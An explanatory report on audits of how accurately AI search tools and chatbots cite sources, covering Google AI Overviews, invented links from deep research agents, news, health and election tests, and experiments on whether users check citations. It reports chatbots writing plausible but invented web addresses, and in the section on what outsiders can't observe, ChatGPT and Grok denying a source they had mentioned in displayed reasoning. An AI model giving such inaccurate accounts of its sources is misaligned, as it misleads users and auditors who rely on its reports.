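An AI Overview is a generated summary with links, which Google places above its ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked several thousand of them in five steps:

1. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, software collected trending searches from Google's public lists for 19 topics, 55,393 in all.
2. It ran each search in a fresh browser with no history. An overview appeared for 7,583 searches, or 13.7%.
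3. It downloaded the pages that the overviews cited, except those on social media.
4. Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, split the overviews into atomic claims, about 13 for each overview.
5. Grok compared each claim with the text of every page its overview cited, and chose one of five labels.

The result was 98,020 labelled claims.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
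| Clear | A cited page states the claim | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars end at around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree with each other | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a flyby) | 2.7% |
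| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |

Claims with the last three labels count as unsupported and make up 11.0% of the total. For 4.1% of claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or disagreed with each other about it. For the other 7.0%, the text the software retrieved didn't address the claim. A claim counted as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, so a reader who opens only the nearest link may find support less often.

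Two people checked the claims Grok extracted from 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but Grok had missed 273 facts, about one in six. They also relabelled 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and their final labels matched Grok's in 98 cases. In the other two, Grok's labels, one "Clear" and one "Vague", were too favourable. If both of those claims lacked support, and the same share of all claims with these labels did too, the unsupported rate would be about 15%, but the 40 verdicts checked for these two labels are too few to make that correction with confidence.

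Other problems suggest that 11.0% is too high. About 14% of the links led to social media pages, which the software didn't read. If those pages supported every "Incorrect" or "Omitted" claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also distorted the results, because Google took temperatures and forecasts from live data and the cited pages had changed by the time the software read them. Only 48% of the claims in the climate category had support, compared with 95% in health and 94% in politics.

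The credibility of a source was almost unrelated to how well it supported the overviews' claims. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 for credibility, using a measure that combines expert and public ratings. The sites in the overviews averaged 0.73, and those on the first page of ordinary results averaged 0.65. But the correlation between credibility and support was only 0.045, so credibility explained about 0.2% of the variation in support. A model can cite a respected news agency and still add a detail that the agency never reported.

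The favourable comparison with ordinary results may also depend on which searches are tested. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI search relied on less credible sources for sensitive questions. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined health, money and similar topics, and found that overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. An AI-generated page can fully support the claim it is cited for and still repeat another model's mistake.

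### The Oumi analysis for The New York Times

At the request of The New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 produced the overviews, and repeated them in February 2026 with Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

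Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, shows that the second pair of figures comes from only 158 searches with usable overviews and citations in both rounds. The percentages are shares of all 158 overviews, including the wrong ones. Among correct answers alone, the figure rose from about 42% to 60%. With so few searches, the true increase could be from roughly 8 to 30 percentage points.

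Google made some of the errors even though it had found the right page. Asked about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it found a page that listed Yo-Yo Ma as a member but answered that there was no record of his induction. Asked when the Bob Marley Museum opened, it cited three pages with conflicting information and gave 1987 instead of 1986.

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Webb replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. This reasonably answers the first objection but not the second, because both sets contain the same unusual kind of question. The Decoder added that OpenAI kept only questions that at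 least one AI model had got wrong, so the questions are harder than most searches.

#### How the two studies compare

A claim error rate of 11% can easily leave more than half of all overviews with an error. If an overview has 13 claims, and each has an 11% chance of being unsupported regardless of the others, the chance of at least one unsupported claim is

$$1-(1-0.11)^{13}\approx 0.78$$

Xu and colleagues observed a lower share, 58%, partly because errors cluster. In 64 overviews, no claim had support, while 3,141 had no unsupported claims. Overviews also vary in length, and short ones contain fewer claims that could be unsupported.

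In Oumi's larger Gemini 3 sample of 1,609 overviews, 57% of the correct answers contained at least one unsupported claim, close to the 58% from the trending searches. This suggests that odd questions don't entirely explain the result.

The studies disagree, however, on the share of individual claims that lack support. Oumi found no support for 33% of 4,876 claims, three times the rate in the other study. It counted only about three claims per overview, apparently because its software judged whole sentences. If a sentence combines three or four facts, and each fact has an 11% chance of lacking support, the sentence will fail about 30% to 37% of the time. That could explain the whole gap, but Oumi's judge also received only the passage that Google's link pointed to, while Grok received the full page. If the returns page gives the 30-day limit in one paragraph and the rule on packaging in another,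 a sentence about both could pass when checked against the full page but fail when checked against a single passage.

### Deep research reports and invented links

A report from a deep research product can contain dozens of links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether such links work. It used existing answers that two deep research products and eight models with ordinary web search had given to the 100 research questions in DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark in English and Chinese.

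Software tried to open each link and, if that failed, looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A dead link counted as invented unless the archive had a copy, which showed that the link had once led to a real page. The archive is incomplete, so some links to real pages that have disappeared will count as invented.

| Product | Dead links | Of all links, apparently invented |
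|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI, deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Invented links made up 10.7% of all links from the two deep research products and 4.8% of those from the eight search models. But Gemini's product supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research links, and OpenAI's had a lower rate than the search average, so the results don't show that deep research in general leads to more invented links. At each product's own rate, a Gemini report with 113 links would contain about 15 invented ones, and an OpenAI report with 41 would contain one or two.

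Gemini's deep research product had one of the highest scores for report quality on the same benchmark, so a good overall score is weak evidence that a report's links are real.

Every dead link from four of OpenAI's search models, including GPT-4o, was one the archive had never recorded. This suggests that the models wrote some addresses themselves instead of copying them from search results. Source IDs that software converts into links avoid that problem.

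Rao and colleagues also tested somewhat newer models on 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. About 8% of the 168,021 links were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share ranged from 4% in mathematics to 17% in healthcare and medicine.

They then gave three models a tool for checking links before answering, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for each. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged as invented. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links in the three main models' final answers, often because sites blocked it. A link checker also doesn't check whether a page supports the claim it is cited for. Onweller and colleagues found that about half of GPT-5.4's citations did not.

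### News

In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. A Google search would have returned every original article within the first three results. These findings describe early AI search tools and are a poor guide to the products of late 2026.

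Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated a broader study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with problems in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems such as outdated or invented details.

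EBU (2025) found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, and attributed this largely to poor sourcing. In the BBC's own part of the study, the figure for Gemini was around half. The same product can therefore get very different results depending on the questions, the language and the journalists who judge it.

The BBC had run a similar test earlier in 2025, so the results from its part of the study can also be compared over time. Across all four assistants, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, according to EBU and BBC. This is better evidence of improvement than a comparison between studies by different organisations.

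At least one replication has followed. A Polish readership research organisation presented it in January 2026, with similar results, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026). DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

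A smaller experiment checked both whether chatbots' links worked and whether the linked articles supported their summaries. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for Quebec's five most important news events and the exact address of at least one article for each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, only 311 of the 839 links (37%) led to an actual article, and only 142 (17% of all links) led to an article that matched the chatbot's summary.

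### Health

A study in the journal BMJ Open tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers judged half of the 250 answers problematic, including 20% highly problematic. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead someone towards an ineffective treatment or harm. The chatbots' references averaged 40% for completeness, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

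The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. The study came out in April 2026, but the tests date from February 2025, so the results may not describe current products.

Tests of newer models are smaller. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* examined the references these assistants gave on rosacea, a common skin condition. The share of invented references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. An assistant may therefore invent few references because it cites carefully or because it rarely cites anything.

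*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, from November 2026, tested four assistants on questions about a wrist injury. It found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers, all from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found none in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. But each assistant gave only 11 answers, and one that makes such an error in one answer out of five would still have about a 9% chance of making none in 11.

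### Elections and politics

Just Facts, a policy research group, gave four paid chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions about US politics and asked them to list the web addresses of their sources. Its president describes the results in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). The chatbots chose the right answer 82% of the time, but only 46% of their 419 sources were valid. The share of valid sources was 57% for ChatGPT 5.5, 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32% for Grok 4.3.

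The other 227 sources failed for different reasons:

- 104 pages didn't exist, and 86 of those had left no trace in the Internet Archive or Google
- 77 pages didn't answer the question
- 18 were about something else
- 15 contradicted the chatbot's answer
- 13 were, in the group's judgment, false

If the 13 false pages matched the chatbots' answers, the rate of citation support would be 49%.

The chatbots may have answered from their weights and then written plausible web addresses, which would explain why correct answers came with bad references. This explanation is uncertain because the article doesn't mention whether web search was on. Each chatbot received all 100 questions in one file, which is an unusual way to use a chatbot. Just Facts published its materials and fixed its method in advance, but it also wrote the questions, decided the correct answers and graded the sources. An independent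 reviewer might disagree with some of its judgments on disputed topics, such as evidence about COVID-19 vaccines.

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about news and politics. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources. The chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of answers about foreign policy. That figure reflects which sources they chose, not whether the sources supported the answers. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic asked to see the data.

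In the most recent test, researchers asked seven AI products practical questions about voting. In October 2026, they found wrong or outdated information in 13.9% of the answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the US broadcaster NPR. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. More than half of the errors apparently posed no such risk, which is why severity matters as well as the error rate. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

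### Why the error rates differ

The table compares the main audits. The dates are those of the tests where known, and otherwise of publication.

| Audit | Result and unit | Questions | Products | Judge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 11% of claims unsupported | Trending Google searches | AI Overviews | Grok 4.1 Fast | March–April 2026 |
| Webb | 57% of correct answers not fully supported | SimpleQA | AI Overviews with Gemini 3 | Oumi's own model | February 2026 |
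| Rao and colleagues | 3–13% of links apparently invented | 100 research questions | Ten models and agents, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro | Link checker and web archive | Published 2026 |
| CJR | Over 60% of answers incorrect | Identify an article from an excerpt | Eight search tools, such as Grok 3 | Researchers | February 2025 |
| EBU | 45% of answers with a significant problem | News | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Journalists | Published October 2025 |
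| BMJ Group | 50% of answers problematic | Health, designed to provoke errors | Five chatbots of early 2025 | Researchers | February 2025 |
| Issues & Insights | 46% of sources valid | Political, multiple choice | ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 | Just Facts | Published August 2026 |
| The Straits Times | 36% of election answers with a factual error | News and politics | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Forum AI's own model | Published May 2026 |
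| Bot Mutiny | 14% of answers wrong or outdated | How to vote | Seven AI products | Researchers | October 2026 |

The choice of unit alone can change the result a lot. In the same study, the figure was 11% when counted by claim and 58% when counted by overview. Long answers look worse when the unit is a whole answer, even if each sentence is as reliable as in a short one.

The choice of questions affects both the error rate and how often a generated answer appears. Grossman and colleagues found overviews for 51.5% of a representative set of real searches but only 8.1% of trending ones. More than half of the trending searches in the study by Xu and colleagues were about sports, so their 11% rate applies to that mix and not to everything people ask Google.

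beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes a widely repeated New York Times estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on Oumi's accuracy rate and Google's five trillion searches a year. A 9% error rate across all those searches would be about 51 million errors an hour, but that assumes that every search produces an overview and that the questions are as hard as those in SimpleQA. If overviews appeared for 13.7% of searches, the same calculation would give 7 million.

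Just Facts and Roy told the chatbots to provide web addresses. An assistant that finds no suitable page may invent an address to comply, when it might otherwise have answered without a link. The tests are useful to people who ask for sources, but may overstate how often invented links appear in ordinary use.

The product names in the table also don't identify exactly which model was tested. "AI Overviews" refers to whatever model Google was running that day, and The Decoder could only guess that the February test involved a lighter version of Gemini 3.

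### What outsiders can't observe

Webb acknowledges that Oumi couldn't know what text Gemini received for each overview. This is the largest gap in the analysis. Google may have supplied other parts of the cited pages, or sources that it didn't show to users. The live data behind the weather answers is clearly one such source.

Unless auditors can see the model's context, they can't tell how many of the supported claims in the overview study came from the model's weights or an uncited page.

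An assistant's answers also don't show how it obtained a text. CJR reports that the free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic's paywalled articles, even though the magazine had blocked Perplexity's crawler. Readers can't tell from the answers whether Perplexity ignored the block or found quotations and copies on other sites.

The reasoning text that assistants display gives only hints about which sources they used. During the politics test, ChatGPT and Grok both mentioned the group Just Facts in the temporary text that appeared while they worked. Their later answers denied this, but ChatGPT then confirmed it and reproduced the text. The mention suggests that the group's website may have been an uncited source.

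Auditors also see only a small sample of what a product does. Google doesn't publish the rules that decide when an overview appears. Grossman and colleagues found that overviews vary more than ordinary results when someone repeats a search, changes its wording slightly or uses a different device. Xu and colleagues searched from Virginia with a browser that had no history, so a user elsewhere might get different text and links. Only Google knows the full mix of questions and answers needed to calculate an error rate for actual users.

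A website's owner can learn slightly more than other outsiders about what caused an answer. If a shop changes the return limit on its page from 30 days to 45, and Google's overview soon does the same, the page or a copy of it probably influenced the answer. If the overview still says 30, the shop can't tell whether Google ignored the page, used an older copy or hadn't read the new version yet.

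## What users do with sources and explanations

The harm from a bad citation depends partly on how many people check it. Suppose the shop's assistant says a customer has 30 days to return an opened laptop, but links to a policy that allows only 14. A customer who doesn't catch the mistake by reading the policy may end up with a laptop they can't return.

### What people say about links and what software records

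The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, published a survey of 1,000 people in the UK in July 2026. Its members lose income when readers don't click links, so it has an interest in the result. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

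The Brussels Times adds a figure of 41% for search results without AI, which roughly fits the 18% reduction that Reeves attributes to AI Overviews. But the newspaper wrongly attributes the 34% to Google's AI search mode and swaps two other numbers. A reader would have to go back to Reeves's articles to notice these errors.

In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries in search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), but browsing logs show that people rarely click on the sources cited. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They found that 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source the overview cited. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with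 an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers collected at most three cited links per overview, in April. Overviews tend to appear for certain kinds of question, and this might explain the difference between 8% and 15%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query, but only an experiment can rule out the effect of other differences between queries.

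*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,065 people in the US who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up. More than 95% of participants in this group and the group using ordinary Google noticed no change or were unsure.

When a Google search triggered an AI overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, not counting ads, compared with 0.61 for people whose browser extension hid it. Overviews therefore cut these clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in a later analysis by Agarwal and Sen. They also raised the share of searches with no such click from 54% to 72%. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. People were equally satisfied with Google either way, but the survey didn't test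 whether they had found the right answers.

Much of the gap between the British survey and the American logs may exist because some survey respondents had any link on the page in mind, not just the citations in the overview. In the experiment, 28% of searches with an overview led to at least one outside website, not far below the 34% of respondents who said they would click. But Agarwal and Sen found that citations inside overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with an overview, people made about three citation clicks per 100 such searches.

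The survey and log results for AI Mode conflict. Respondents said they were slightly more likely to click in AI Mode than in a search with an overview. But in the logs, the people whom Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per conversation, compared with 0.52 per search on ordinary Google. Many of them dropped out early, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Citations can attract far more clicks when people have come to read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers who used The Washington Post's search function in late 2024. Some saw an AI answer above the ordinary results, with links to up to five of the newspaper's articles. Clicks on cited articles rose by 14 percentage points as a share of searches, while clicks on ordinary results fell by 21 points. People who search a newspaper's website probably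 want articles, so a shop shouldn't expect similar numbers. Lee and colleagues also point out that readers may click for more detail rather than to verify anything.

People don't often check an answer's sources, even when they have to judge whether the answer is accurate. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students this task with nine assistants. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. The study is very small and used assistants from mid-2025.

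### Whether citations raise trust

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*) asked 303 people to type ten questions of their own into a website. Each person received short ChatGPT answers with no citations, one or five. Some people got valid citations, which a web search had found using the finished answer. Others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Even the valid citations were post-rationalised, because ChatGPT had written the answer without them.

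Participants rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, and answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), where checking meant hovering over a number to see a web address.

Answers whose citations people checked received lower trust ratings. When people checked random citations, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit of citations therefore seems to disappear once people look at bad ones. But participants chose what to check, so this is only a correlation, and sceptical people may check more and trust less.

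A much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), showed 4,927 US adults the same Google AI answers to nine questions on topics such as vaccines and gun control. Different groups saw different additions to the answers. The table shows the effect of each addition compared with the plain AI answer.

| Addition | Trust, on a 7-point scale | Time on the page |
|---|---|---|
| References with links | +0.09 | +5.9 seconds |
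| Explanation of how AI search works | No clear change | No clear change |
| Colours showing the model's certainty | −0.16 | −5.1 seconds |
| Share of users who found the answer helpful | No clear change on average | No clear change |

The effect of references is statistically clear but small. Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, and found no detectable change in trust. They conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid, but the test doesn't establish this, because they changed only one link per answer and most participants may never have opened it. The estimate for irrelevant links is also too imprecise to rule out that the bad link cancelled the whole benefit of adding references.

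The name of the source may matter more to users than the link. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports that in the AOP's survey, trust in an answer was above 90% among people who completely trusted the outlet it cited, about 25% among those who were neutral and about 10% among those who completely distrusted it. Judging an answer by the outlet it cites is risky, because in Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, a website's credibility was almost unrelated to whether it supported the claim.

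Trust can also discourage checking. About 32% of people who completely trusted the source said they would stop at the answer, as did 35% of those who completely distrusted it.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Trust ratings don't show whether people make better decisions. To measure that, researchers have to include wrong answers and count how often people accept them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did this with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Each participant saw a mixture of the eight combinations.

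The explanations were the kind of supporting details chatbots usually give, and they didn't have to describe how the model reached its answer. They made people rely on Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources did better because they reduced reliance on wrong answers, though they increased reliance on right ones by less than explanations did. Both explanations and sources made people more confident.

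People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so the evidence for a general rule is limited. Still, the result suggests that a wrong answer is more dangerous when its explanation is fluent and consistent.

The benefit of sources in this experiment is compatible with the finding that citations raise trust. In an invented example, an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Without sources, people accept 64 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. With sources, they accept 68 and 12. Their trust has risen, because they accept 80 answers instead of 78, but they make fewer mistakes. This improvement depends on people using the sources. Kim and colleagues' participants had a question to answer correctly and the links in front of them, while a customer who just wants to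 know whether to keep the box may not check the sources.

### Designs that make checking easier

An early usability study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, cited by Chapekis and colleagues, identified 16 failure modes of answer engines, which are search tools that write an answer with sources. The study can show designers what to fix, but its 21 participants are too few to measure how often each problem misleads people. Later experiments with random links, broken links and wrong answers test the effects of some of these problems separately.

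A simple improvement is to show the evidence within the assistant's interface. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people often ignored links to outside pages but engaged more with evidence built into the interface, for example behind a dropdown button. Of the nine assistants that Ouyang and Narechania examined, seven showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference. A preview helps only if it contains the relevant text. For the laptop answer, the customer would need to see the sentence "30 days for unopened laptops, 14 for opened ones" to spot the error immediately, not just a page title and logo. Highlighting that sentence on the full page would also save the customer from searching for it and let them read the conditions around it.

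A quoted passage can still mislead if the software leaves out a condition that qualifies it, so designers need to test quoted passages with wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a suitable experiment, in which participants judge facts that an AI system has extracted from science news, about 30% of them incorrect. Participants receive either the original PDF, the three most relevant passages or a model's explanation. The researchers measure accuracy, speed, confidence and how often people accept an answer. They need the last measure because someone who accepts every answer will be right about 70% of the time without catching any errors.

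Telling users how uncertain a model is has had mixed results. Li and Aral used coloured highlighting to show where a model had high or low confidence in its text. The highlighting lowered trust even when it marked some text as highly certain, and lowered it further when it marked only uncertain text. People also spent less time on the page, so the colours didn't prompt them to look more carefully. The experiment measured trust in the answers, not whether people could tell right ones from wrong ones, so it can't show whether their decisions improved. Earlier studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed found that some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately and others don't.

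Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting inconsistencies and other signs of unreliability, but advise testing such features with users before release. For the shop, highlighting should make customers doubt "30 days" when the assistant has found conflicting policies, without making them doubt a correct answer about postage, which a general warning under every answer can't do.

### Whether a few careful readers are enough

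Citations might protect readers who never open them. Even if only one reader in a hundred checks a source, that reader can report errors, and a company that knows this has a reason to be careful. The opposing view is that most people treat a citation as a sign of reliability without checking it, so a product can gain trust from bad citations. Li and Aral call this a "veneer of rigor".

Which view is right depends partly on how many people see the same error. Let *c* be the share of readers who open the source, *d* the share of those who notice the error, and *r* the share of those who report it. If *n* people see the error and act independently, the chance of at least one report is

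$$1-(1-c\,d\,r)^n$$

Suppose 1% of readers open the source, half of those notice the error, and one in 20 of those who notice report it. With 1,000 readers, the chance that at least one person reports it is 22%, and with 10,000 it is 92%. A newspaper article can easily have that many readers. But an assistant writes a new answer for each customer, so an error caused by the random choice of a token may have only one reader.

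Errors with a lasting cause can recur until someone removes the cause. If a shop's index still contains an old returns policy, the assistant may give hundreds of customers the wrong returns limit, worded differently each time. One complaint can protect everyone who asks later if the engineers can trace the answer to that page and remove it, but it doesn't help customers who have already relied on the wrong limit.

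In Ding and colleagues' experiment, checking citations was not confined to a few unusually careful people. Of those who received citations, 42% checked at least one answer, and those who checked did so for an average of 2.3 answers out of about ten. But participants saw only web addresses, so they could detect a link to an unrelated site but not a returns page with the wrong number of days.

Auditors check answers more thoroughly than customers do, and they need citations to do it. Their results can help customers choose an assistant, but usually arrive months later and cover only a sample of answers. The shop's staff could check a random sample of its citations every week, which would find recurring errors without waiting for a customer to click on a source.
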